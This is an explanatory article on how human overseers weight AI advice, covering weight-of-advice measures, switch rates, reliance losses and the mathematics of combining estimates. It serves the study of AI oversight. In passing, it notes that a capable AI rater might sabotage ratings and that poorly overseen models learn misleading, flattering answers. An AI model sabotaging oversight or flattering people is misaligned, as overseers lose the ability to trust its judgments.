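# How human overseers weight AI advice, and when discounting it improves oversight

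## What it means to weight advice, and how researchers measure it

A person who checks an AI system's work often has help from another AI system, and must decide how far that help should change their own judgment. For example, a rater may have to judge whether a sentence in a chatbot's answer is true. The rater thinks it is, but an AI assistant with a search engine labels it false and shows its reasons. The rater can keep their answer, switch, or check for themselves. Psychologists study this as how much weight the rater gives to advice. Here, the overseer is the person who makes the final judgment, and the advisor is the person or AI system that offers a judgment, an argument or evidence.

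In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to rate the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers, sometimes with help from an AI fact-checker. Without that help, individual raters matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. The fact-checker alone matched them 87.7% of the time.

Numbers like these are why oversight now relies on AI help. Developers train models partly on human judgments of what the models produce. When the outputs become too hard for people to evaluate, that training starts to reward answers that merely look good, including misleading and flattering ones. The proposed remedy, called "amplified oversight", is to use AI to strengthen people's ability to supervise AI, even in areas where the AI outperforms them. Jain and colleagues argue against removing the person and having one AI system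 grade another. They argue that people and AI systems make different mistakes, that human values change and someone has to ask people about them, and that a sufficiently capable AI rater might sabotage the rating.

All of those reasons depend on the person sometimes reaching a different answer from the assistant's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, warns that raters who receive a ready answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Such raters would be exactly as accurate as the assistant and share all its blind spots, while raters who always ignored it would do no better than raters with no assistant. The value of the oversight therefore depends on how raters use advice when they neither always follow it nor always ignore it, which is harder to measure than it looks.

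### The three-step experiment

Laboratory research on advice mostly uses a three-step design called the judge-advisor system, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits to Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The overseer (the "judge") first makes a judgment alone, for instance about the distance between two cities, then sees the advisor's judgment, and finally keeps or revises the first judgment. The advisor can be another participant, an expert or an algorithm. The difference between the overseer's first and final judgments shows the advice's influence.

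For numerical estimates, that record takes the form of the *weight of advice*. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the usual formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the overseer first estimates 100, the advisor says 140, and the overseer settles on 110. The overseer has moved 10 units out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.25. It is called a weight because 110 is the weighted average of the two estimates, with 0.75 on the overseer's first estimate and 0.25 on the advice. A weight of 0 means the overseer did not move, 0.5 means they moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

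The fraction is undefined or hard to interpret in some cases. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the advice is 102, an overseer who moves from 100 to 101 scores 0.5, which may reflect only a preference for round or odd numbers. In the original example, an overseer who goes past the advice and ends at 150 scores 1.25.

Averaging weights across trials causes more trouble than edge cases do, because different ways of using advice can produce the same mean. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe a person who ignores advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30%. That person has the same mean weight, 0.3, as someone who moves 30% of the way towards the advice every time, even though the first person never averages the two estimates. The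 example is consistent with earlier work by Soll and Larrick, who plotted individual weights and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. To tell the two patterns apart, Love and colleagues had each participant estimate the mix of blue and orange pixels in a display over many near-identical trials. They then plotted the size of each shift against the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate. Steady averaging shows up as a single sloping line, and a mixture of ignoring and adopting as two separate lines.

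A mean weight of 0.3 can result from different behaviors, and the difference between them matters a good deal for oversight. Someone who moves 30% of the way toward the advice every time applies a *uniform discount*, cutting all advice from the source by the same amount. Someone who fully adopts 30% of the advice and ignores the rest might be choosing at random, or might have noticed something wrong in the cases they rejected, which is a *selective discount*.

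Researchers also can't tell from a weight alone whether the overseer used the advice well. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that many experiments report a weight without any reference value to compare it with. Equal weighting is right only when the advice is exactly as reliable as the overseer's own estimate. In one experiment that the chapter describes, Schultze and colleagues gave participants "advice" from a random number generator, so any weight above zero was too much. When the advisor is a real expert, a weight of 0.5 can be too little. *Egocentric discounting* means giving advice less weight than its accuracy deserves because one's own opinion counts for more. Showing that it occurred requires comparing the weight a person gave, typically about a third in these experiments, with the best weight for the accuracies involved, which has to be calculated.

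### Yes-or-no judgments

A rater who must judge a chatbot's sentence "true" or "false" cannot move partway between the two answers, so researchers count cases instead. The crudest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final judgments that match the advice. It can overstate the advice's influence because it includes cases in which the overseer had already reached the same answer alone.

The *switch rate* is an improvement, since it counts how often the overseer abandons a first answer for the advisor's. Studies differ on what to divide by. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, define it as a percentage of all decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only over cases where the person and the AI disagree, reasoning that when they agree, one cannot tell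 whom the person relied on. If a rater and an assistant disagree on 30 sentences out of 100, and the rater switches on 12 of them, the switch rate is 12% by the first definition and 40% by the second. Guo and colleagues' definition is more informative for oversight, which is mainly concerned with disagreements.

A switch rate of 40% could describe an overseer who switches whenever the advisor is right or one who switches whenever it is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore split the switch rate into two measures. The first is how often people switched when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Subtracting the second measure from one gives the rate at which people take incorrect advice. The gap between the rates for correct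 and incorrect advice reflects the overseer's *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

Schemmer and colleagues tested this on 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the advice switched to it in 29.6% of the cases where doing so would have corrected an error, and kept their own answer in 71.9% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice to a high degree. That seems too generous, because these participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as they switched to right advice. Their reluctance to switch had very little to do with whether the advice was right. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the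 advice and 53.9% after it. A second group also saw which words had most influenced the AI's verdict. This group took correct advice 38.9% of the time and incorrect advice 30.6% of the time, which suggests a slight ability to tell them apart.

If AI advice is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people accept more of it will raise the total share of cases they handle appropriately, even if they get no better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which adding written explanations to AI advice raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants spot errors.

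### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use an example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right seven times. The final judgment is correct when the overseer accepts correct advice or overrides incorrect advice. Five hypothetical overseers with the same AI might perform as follows.

| Overseer | Advice accepted (of 10) | Correct advice accepted (of 7) | Incorrect advice accepted (of 3) | Correct final judgments (of 10) |
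|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

C and D accept the same amount of advice, but one gets everything right and the other does worse than a coin flip. A accepts all the advice and E accepts less than half, yet they are equally accurate. B accepts 90% of the advice, and the results would have been better without B's involvement.

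On yes-or-no questions, an overseer improves on the AI exactly when more than half of their overrides are right. Correct acceptances count equally toward the AI's score and the final score, so the difference between the two is the number of correct overrides minus the number of wrong ones. E overrides six times and is right three times, so E's final score is the same as the AI's.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

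*Over-reliance* is accepting advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right. Both terms refer to behavior, which can differ from trust. A person can distrust an assistant and follow it anyway to save time. Love and colleagues point to several studies in which people's reported trust did not match their behavior.

Papers that define over-reliance differently can report different amounts of it from identical behavior. Suppose the rater believes a false sentence, the assistant confirms it, and the rater's final answer is "true". Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies use an older convention that counts this as over-reliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who leave such cases out because the advice didn't change the rater's answer.

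Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally that both definitions judge the overseer with hindsight. If an assistant is right nine times in ten and nothing about the present case looks odd, following its advice is sensible even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The usual definitions also produce a paradox. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors in such experiments, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which the definitions count as over-reliance.

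Their way out is to compare the overseer with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right. They then ask what that ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real overseer did. Some invented figures show how it works. Say the AI alone scores 80, the person alone 70, the ideal decision-maker 90, the ideal decision-maker at the overseer's rate of following 87, and the actual overseer 78. The 3 points between 90 and 87 are the *reliance loss*, the price of following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The 9 points between 87 and 78 are the *discrimination loss*, the price of following it in the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the 10 points between 80 and 90, the most that collaboration could add, to make experiments comparable.)

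Telling the overseer to trust all of the assistant's advice less changes how often they follow it, so it can recover at most the 3 points. Recovering the other 9 requires the overseer to get better at knowing when to discount the advice.

The score of 80 in the example is also the threshold for *complementarity*, which means that the combined judgment is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. A person can improve a great deal with the AI's help without reaching that threshold. In Jain and colleagues' task, a rater who improved from 75% to 85% with the fact-checker's help would still be less accurate than the fact-checker alone, at 87.7%. Schemmer and colleagues add that complementarity requires errors that follow some pattern. If the AI's errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to always follow whichever party is more accurate on average.

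An advisor's confidence can expose a pattern in its errors. *Calibrated confidence* is stated confidence that matches how often the source is right, so that labels given with 60% confidence are correct about 60% of the time. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and used the share that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 0.62 or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, far below its overall score, which gives an overseer a reason to check those sentences more carefully. Calibration alone is not enough, because an assistant that reported 88% confidence on every sentence and was right on 88% of them would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help an overseer choose which ones to doubt.

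### Influence that leaves no trace in the numbers

Weight of advice, the switch rate and Schemmer and colleagues' two rates all require a first judgment, made before the person sees the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected one. Much real work doesn't, because the AI's verdict is already on the screen when the person opens the case. If an overseer would have said "true" alone but says "false" because they saw the assistant's label first, the label has changed their answer completely, but there is no switch to count.

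In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice changes how people use it. They had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's inferences together with the image, while others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis when the AI disagreed. Researchers need an initial judgment to measure how people weight advice, but asking for one changes how they weight it. A low switch rate may therefore partly reflect people sticking to what they have just written down.

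The direction of the effect also varies. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it and gave fewer estimates close to it than people who had made their own estimate first. The radiologists marked findings as present or absent, while Rader and colleagues' participants made estimates, which may account for some of the difference. Either way, a weight measured in a three-step experiment may not apply to a workplace where the advice comes first.

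Experiments that compare raters with and without an assistant don't need to record a rater's first judgment. Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance as how much less accurate raters with the assistant were than raters without it, on sentences the assistant got wrong. This measure captures influence at any stage, but only on average, not for a particular rater and sentence. They concede that sorting sentences by the assistant's final label is rough, since an assistant can reach a wrong verdict and still find useful evidence.

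Advice can also change how sure people are without changing their answer. An overseer who estimates 100, hears 101 and stays at 100 has a weight of advice of zero, but may now feel certain. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) argue in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that researchers have defined heeding advice too narrowly by focusing on single best guesses, because people also revise how likely they think other answers are. In oversight, this change in confidence can matter as much as the answer, since an overseer who feels certain has little reason to check a source or ask a colleague.

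These measures are even harder to apply to conversations. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who works through a problem with a chatbot may never reach a distinct moment of accepting or rejecting anything. The chatbot's text may be partly right, the person may keep one claim and drop another, and earlier turns may already have shaped how they frame the question. The paper suggests tracking influence turn by turn, recording whether people open the sources, and planting errors in controlled studies to compare how often people rely on an output with how often it is correct.

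## The best weight for honest advice: what the mathematics says

A weight of 0.3 counts as egocentric discounting only if the best weight was higher, so researchers need a way to calculate the best weight. This is simple when the advisor is honestly trying to give the right answer, but advice meant to mislead needs a different theory. When the advice is a number, an overseer who gives all advice the same middling weight can often be more accurate than both their own first estimates and the advisor's. But when it is a yes-or-no judgment, following the same share of all advice is never more accurate than both the overseer's first judgments and the advisor's.

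### The best weight on a numerical estimate

Suppose an overseer and an advisor each estimate a series of distances between cities. Assume that both are unbiased, so their errors average out to zero over many questions, and that their errors are independent, so knowing that the overseer's guess is too high doesn't help predict whether the advisor's is. Because both are unbiased, the *error variance* of each is the average of their squared errors, written V₁ for the overseer and V₂ for the advisor.

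If the overseer puts a weight of w on the advice, the error in the final estimate is (1 − w) times the overseer's error plus w times the advisor's. Squaring this produces a term that multiplies the two errors together, but with independent errors that term averages zero. What remains is:

final error variance = (1 − w)²V₁ + w²V₂

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is −2(1 − w)V₁ + 2wV₂, which equals zero at the lowest point, where

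best weight on the advice = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting, because each estimate's weight is proportional to one divided by its error variance. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same formula by assuming that errors follow a bell curve and finding the true value that makes the two estimates most likely. In their example, the overseer's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, so the best weight for the advice is 75%. The combined estimate then has an error variance of 0.25² × 3 + 0.75² × 1 = 0.75, a quarter lower than the advisor's own, so including the overseer's estimate improves the result even though it is much less accurate than the advisor's.

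### Which weights beat both

An overseer can reach a final estimate more accurate than either their own or the advisor's without using the exact best weight. Let m be the advisor's error variance divided by the overseer's, so that m is below 1 when the advisor is more accurate. The best weight on the advice is then 1/(1 + m). For any weight w, the final variance, as a multiple of the overseer's, is (1 − w)² + mw².

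The pair beats the overseer when that expression is below 1, which simplifies to w < 2/(1 + m). It beats the advisor when the expression is below m. Rearranged, that condition is (w − 1)((1 + m)w − (1 − m)) < 0, which holds when w lies between (1 − m)/(1 + m) and 1. To beat both, the weight must therefore satisfy

(1 − m)/(1 + m) < w < 2/(1 + m)

and must also lie between 0 and 1. The limits follow from the shape of the curve, which is symmetrical around the best weight. At w = 1 the final estimate is simply the advisor's, so the weight equally far below the best one does exactly as well as the advisor. With variances of 3 and 1, any weight between 0.5 and 1 beats both.

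Now take a weight of 0.39, a little more than the third that people typically give in laboratory experiments. It exceeds the lower limit only if 1 − m < 0.39(1 + m), which means m > 0.61/1.39, or about 0.44. Below that, the overseer makes the advisor's estimates worse. An m of 0.44 corresponds to an overseer whose typical error is about one and a half times the advisor's, which isn't a large gap. (A weight of 0.39 is also too much when m exceeds about 4.13, because the advice is then so poor that it makes the overseer worse.)

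Underweighting advice does little harm when the advisor is only as accurate as the overseer. With m = 1, the best weight, 0.5, halves the overseer's error variance, and a weight of 0.39 still reduces it to 52%. A rater could therefore discount colleagues' advice without much harm, carry the habit over to a more accurate AI system, and do worse than the system alone. The range of weights that beat both the overseer and the AI alone narrows as the AI improves. If the AI's error variance is a tenth of the overseer's, only weights above 0.82 beat both, and the best weight, 0.91, removes just 9% of the AI's error variance.

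### Averaging, choosing and misjudged ability

People seldom know their error variances. In a 2009 paper, Soll and Larrick compared two habits that don't require them: averaging the two estimates equally and choosing whichever source seems more accurate. According to Bednarik and Schultze, these habits covered about two-thirds of the responses in Soll and Larrick's four experiments, with choosing alone close to half. Soll and Larrick's model, PAR, depends on the probability that the overseer detects who is better, how much the two differ in ability, and how much of the information in their estimates is redundant.

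Averaging two estimates reduces error when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. If the true distance is 130 km and the estimates are 120 and 150, the errors are 10 and 20, or 15 on average. The average of the estimates is 135, which is off by only 5. If the estimates are 140 and 150, both are too high, and their average is off by 15, the same as the average of their errors. Over a series of estimates, averaging therefore has a lower mean error than the average source if bracketing occurs even once.

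Equal averaging beats the better source only when the worse source's error variance is less than three times the better's, or equivalently when its typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. If the advisor's error variance is m times the overseer's, averaging gives an error variance of (1 + m)/4 times the overseer's. This is lower than the overseer's when m is below 3 and lower than the advisor's when m is above 1/3.

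Even that threshold assumes a chooser who always picks the right party. Suppose the overseer's variance is 4 and the advisor's is 1, so averaging gives 1.25. If the chooser picks the advisor with probability q, the expected result is q + 4(1 − q), which falls below 1.25 only when q exceeds about 92%. Few people are likely to be that reliable. *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions* notes that most research on the question stresses how hard it is to recognize experts. Soll and Larrick concluded that averaging is usually better, except when the difference in ability is large and easy to see. Overseers of AI may meet this exception more often than most people who take advice, because developers can measure an AI system's accuracy on thousands of cases and report it. A bias that both parties share also favors choosing, because averaging can't remove it.

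Soll and Larrick's comparison leaves out unequal weights, which Bednarik and Schultze add. Their overseer tries to use the best weight but misjudges relative ability by a factor p. The overseer believes the ratio is pm and so puts a weight of 1/(1 + pm) on the advice. If p is 1 the overseer is right about the ratio, and if p is 3 the overseer overrates their own relative ability threefold. The final variance, again as a multiple of the overseer's, is

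m(1 + p²m) / (1 + pm)²

Comparing this with m and with 1 gives the values of p for which the combined estimate is more accurate than either member's own. The value of p must be below 2/(1 − m) when the advisor is more accurate, and above (m − 1)/(2m) when the overseer is. Any p between one half and 2 meets both conditions whatever the value of m, so an overseer can misjudge relative ability by a factor of two in either direction and still improve on both estimates.

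Discounting by a factor of three can be too much. If the advisor's variance is a tenth of the overseer's and p is 3, the overseer gives the advice 77% of the weight when 91% would be best. The final estimate's variance is then 0.112 times the overseer's, which is worse than the 0.1 from using the advice alone.

Bednarik and Schultze found that equal averaging is still best when abilities are similar and the overseer misjudges them badly. Choosing one party's answer beats imperfect weighting only when the overseer correctly identifies the better party but severely underestimates the gap, as in the example just given. They also tested an overseer who averages until one party seems three times as accurate, then switches to choosing. Weighting did better over a wide range, mainly because the switching overseer often chose when they should have averaged. For example, if the overseer's error variance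 is 2 and the advisor's is 1, but the overseer thinks the advisor is four times as accurate, the switching overseer chooses the advisor's answer, which has an error variance of 1. Averaging would reduce that to 0.75, and weighting by the mistaken ratio would reduce it to 0.72, close to the best possible 0.67.

Forecasters often combine many sources, and they usually find that plain averages beat carefully estimated weights because estimating each weight adds error. Bednarik and Schultze argue that this error matters less with one advisor, since the overseer has only one ratio to estimate.

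### When the two make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a convenient assumption, but a person and an AI system may well rely on the same web page or fall for the same misleading photograph. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for errors that always move together, and let C = ρ√(V₁V₂). The term that earlier averaged zero now adds 2w(1 − w)C to the final variance, and the best weight becomes

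best weight on the advice = (V₁ − C) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

with a final variance of V₁V₂(1 − ρ²) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2C). For two equally accurate sources, as Clements (2017) shows, the final variance is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either one. Independent errors halve the variance, while a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by only a tenth.

When the sources differ in accuracy, correlation between their errors lowers the best weight for the less accurate one. The overseer's share in the formula is V₂ − C divided by the same denominator, and it reaches zero when ρ equals √V₂/√V₁, the smaller typical error divided by the larger. With variances of 3 for the overseer and 1 for the advisor, that happens at a correlation of about 0.58. At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight for the advice is 84%, instead of 75% with no correlation, and the overseer's contribution removes about 8% of the advisor's error variance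 instead of 25%. The range of advice weights that beat both sources also narrows to those above 0.68.

Beyond the zero point, the formula gives the less accurate party a negative weight. Suppose that party is the person, who estimates 120 while the AI estimates 110. The best answer is then below 110, because the person tends to make the same errors as the AI but larger, so their higher estimate suggests that the AI's is already too high. Few overseers would accept having their judgment used this way. Forecasters also usually set negative weights to zero, according to *Too similar to combine*, a study of such weights in economic forecasting. This isn't optimal in theory, but it makes the weights more stable, and negative weights tend to arise when the data give only imprecise estimates of the best weights.

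How much a person adds to oversight therefore depends on both their accuracy and how much their errors overlap with the AI's. A fairly inaccurate rater can improve the result if their errors are unrelated to the AI's, while a more accurate rater who tends to make the same errors as the AI may add nothing.

### Yes-or-no judgments

When an overseer and an AI advisor each judge whether a sentence is true, both may be right, both may be wrong, or only one may be right. Let a be the share of cases where only the AI is right and b the share where only the overseer is right. The AI's accuracy minus the overseer's is then a − b.

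Assume for now that the overseer keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. Their use of advice then matters only in the a and b cases, where the two disagree. Let t be the rate at which the overseer takes correct advice in the a cases, and f the rate at which they take incorrect advice in the b cases. Compared with working alone, the overseer gains a case whenever they switch to a correct answer and loses one whenever they switch to an incorrect answer:

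gain over the person = a × t − b × f

Compared with the AI alone, the pair gains whenever the overseer rejects incorrect advice and loses whenever they reject correct advice:

gain over the AI = b × (1 − f) − a × (1 − t)

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this accounting that assumes the person's and the AI's errors are independent. The expressions above hold without that assumption, because a and b already reflect how much the errors overlap.

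Under a uniform discount, the overseer follows a fixed share u of the advice that contradicts them, whether it is right or wrong, so t and f both equal u. The gain over the person is then u(a − b), and the gain over the AI is (1 − u)(b − a). Because a − b and b − a have opposite signs unless both are zero, the overseer can never beat both the person and the AI. Their accuracy is (1 − u) times the person's plus u times the AI's, which puts it between the two.

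*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a special case of this result, in which a coin toss settles each disagreement and the final accuracy is the average of the overseer's and the AI's. The conclusion also holds if the overseer sometimes reverses answers on which both agree, provided the overseer does so at random and the two accuracies average better than chance. Agreed answers are then right more often than wrong, so random reversals lower accuracy.

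To beat both, the overseer must therefore take correct advice more often than incorrect advice (t > f). The participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review study took both kinds at almost the same rate, so they were applying something very close to a uniform discount. Encouraging such people to trust the AI more or less in general could not have raised them above the better of the two.

### Why numbers are different

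A uniform weight can beat both parties on numerical estimates because the overseer can give an answer that neither party gave. Errors of +20 and −10, for example, partly cancel when the overseer chooses a number between the two estimates. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the same point about averaging, and adds that with several categories to choose from, a person and an AI may settle on one that neither proposed at first. A true-or-false question has no answer in between, so one party's error can't partly cancel the other's.

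The type of question is only part of the explanation, because an overseer can also treat numbers as if they were yes-or-no answers, adopting some estimates completely and ignoring the rest. Suppose Love and colleagues' two people, who have the same mean weight of 0.3, each have an advisor who is as accurate as they are and whose errors are independent of theirs. The person who moves 30% of the way every time ends up with 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of their original error variance. The person who adopts 30% of the advice at random and ignores the rest still has 0.7 + 0.3 = 100% of it.

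### How much discrimination is enough

Taking correct advice more often than incorrect advice is necessary but not sufficient. If the AI is the more accurate party, the expression for the gain over it requires

(1 − f) / (1 − t) > a / b

The overseer must reject incorrect advice more than a/b times as often as correct advice. This ratio grows with the AI's lead in accuracy and with the overlap between its errors and the overseer's. In Jain and colleagues' task, unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI fact-checker 87.7%. If their errors were independent, only the AI would be right on 21.8% of sentences (a) and only the rater on 9.2% (b), so raters would have to reject incorrect advice more than about 2.4 times as often as correct advice. If both were wrong on an additional 5% of all sentences, with the same accuracies, a and b would each fall by 5 points, to 16.8% and 4.2%,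 and the ratio would rise to 4.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) checks in seven clinical datasets whether overrides were right more often than wrong. In one dataset, clinicians looked for inflammatory lesions in small-bowel endoscopies with help from a simulated AI. Out of 4,480 judgments, only the AI was right on 534 and only the clinician on 397. The clinicians took the correct advice in 184 of the 534 cases (34%) and the incorrect advice in 61 of the 397 (15%), so they could tell correct advice from incorrect advice to some extent.

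This gained them 184 − 61 = 123 correct judgments compared with working alone. But they still did slightly worse than the AI, because only 49% of their overrides were right (336 right, 350 wrong). They also changed 13 answers on which they had agreed with the AI, which lost them a net 7 more correct judgments. Their final accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 77.7% alone and 80.8% for the AI.

A person can fall short in this way because they can't tell good advice from bad, or because they reject too much of both. Berger and colleagues separate these causes using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It measures an overseer's ability to tell good advice from bad, called discrimination and written d′ ("d-prime"), separately from their general leaning toward accepting or rejecting advice. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination. At a d′ of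 1, an overseer with no leaning accepts 69% of correct advice and 31% of incorrect advice. A more accepting overseer with the same d′ would accept more of both.

The table applies their model to Jain and colleagues' two accuracies, assuming independent errors. It compares an overseer with no leaning to one with the best possible leaning. The acceptance rates cover only cases where the overseer and the AI disagree.

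| Discrimination (d′) | No leaning: correct / incorrect advice taken | Gain over the AI (points) | Best leaning: correct / incorrect advice taken | Gain over the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | −6.3 | 100% / 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60% / 40% | −3.2 | 98% / 93% | +0.1 |
| 1 | 69% / 31% | −0.4 | 91% / 64% | +1.4 |
| 2 | 84% / 16% | +4.3 | 92% / 28% | +4.9 |

An overseer with weak discrimination does best by accepting almost everything, and even then adds only a tenth of a point. With a d′ of 1, an overseer who leans toward neither accepting nor rejecting makes the pair slightly worse than the AI alone, while a more accepting overseer with the same discrimination makes it better. Advice to "be more skeptical" would hurt both of these overseers. A general shift in skepticism can still help someone who has some discrimination and leans the wrong way, but it can't make up for a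 lack of discrimination.

### Confidence as a source of discrimination

An overseer can discriminate without knowing the right answer by comparing how sure each party is. A rater who is 60% sure that a sentence is true might switch if the assistant is 90% sure it is false, but keep their answer if they are 95% sure themselves. Even if the rater discounts the assistant's stated confidence by the same amount every time, whether they switch depends on the case. This means t and f can differ, so the proof about uniform discounts doesn't rule out beating both in this way.

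Relying on confidence isn't guaranteed to work, even when everyone's confidence is perfectly calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. An invented set of 120 sentences shows how this can happen to an overseer who always follows whoever is more confident.

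| Sentences | Rater | Assistant | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% sure, right | 90% sure, right | right |
| 10 | 90% sure, wrong | 80% sure, right | wrong |
| 10 | 80% sure, right | 90% sure, wrong | wrong |
| 6 | 80% sure, right | 80% sure, right | right |
| 4 | 80% sure, wrong | 80% sure, wrong | wrong |

The rater and the assistant each judge the same 120 sentences. Each is 90% sure on 100 sentences and right on 90 of them, and 80% sure on the other 20 and right on 16. Both are therefore perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 106 sentences in total. Following whichever is more confident gives only 96 right answers, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree. An overseer needs to know how often a source is right when someone else disagrees with it, and calibration doesn't measure that.

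Peng and colleagues identify one safe exception. A calibrated party that is completely certain is always right, so one party can make the decisions while the other overrides them only when completely certain of a mistake. Being 95% sure isn't enough for the guarantee. Other successful ways of combining judgments rely either on independent errors or on records of how both parties' answers relate to the truth. Nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI system err independently, so Peng and colleagues recommend using records. In the invented example, the records would show that the less confident party is right in every disagreement, and an overseer who used that fact would get 116 sentences right.

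*Confidence-based routing* also needs records. It uses the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is high and a person's answer when it is low. The AI is more likely to be wrong on low-confidence cases, but the person may find them just as hard. Routing improves on the AI only if people are more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive, and developers have to measure that by having people judge those cases.

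## Laboratory studies of advice from other people

The best weight to give advice is easiest to work out when the adviser has similar ability. Psychologists have studied that case since the 1990s, usually with students who estimate dates, distances or calories and then see another student's estimate. These experiments are the main evidence for egocentric discounting, and they show which features of advice people respond to when they can't check it directly.

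### How much weight people give

Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, who on average moved 39% of the way from their own estimate to the advice. How the experimenters described the advisor mattered most. People moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality, for instance by presenting the advisor as an expert. Age, gender and national culture made no measurable difference.

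Bailey and colleagues conclude that people's use of advice depends on their beliefs about the advisor's accuracy, not on the advisor's actual accuracy. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because they could code actual accuracy for only 35% of the results and so left it out of the analysis that compared the influences. The average weight of 39% on advice is probably a little high, because their tests suggest that some studies with low weights were never published, and because researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero instead of a negative number.

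Whether 39% is too little weight depends on who the advisor is. When an experimenter randomly pairs participants with advisors from the same population, each is equally likely to be the more accurate. The more a participant knows relative to others, the less they should move toward the advice. But the best weights on the two estimates in a pair add up to 100%, so the best weight on advice averages 50% over many random pairs. A mean well below 50% therefore shows that people as a group undervalue advice, although no single person's weight can show this.

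*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports an experiment of this kind, in which 30 undergraduates estimated the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw an estimate that a computer had picked at random from the answers of 50 other students, and gave a final answer, with a bonus for accuracy. The advisors were off by 49.6 years on average and the participants by about 56, so the advice deserved roughly half the weight. Participants gave it 27%, and even the less knowledgeable half gave it only 33%.

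Giving the advice so little weight added only slightly to their error, as expected mathematically for people of similar accuracy. The advice still reduced their mean error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv calculated with hindsight that the best weight averaged 0.44, 0.17 more than they gave. Adding 0.17 to the weight in every response would have cut the error by about another year for the more knowledgeable half and 2.6 years for the rest.

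Discounting advice loses more accuracy when there are several advisors. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had students estimate the calories in 20 foods and then showed them five other people's estimates of each. The students' mean error fell from 91.2 calories to 76.2, but a simple average of all six estimates would have been off by only 55.2. Averaging two randomly chosen estimates gives an error of 74.1, so the students gained no more from five advisors than they could have by averaging their own estimate with one advisor's.

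### What the average hides

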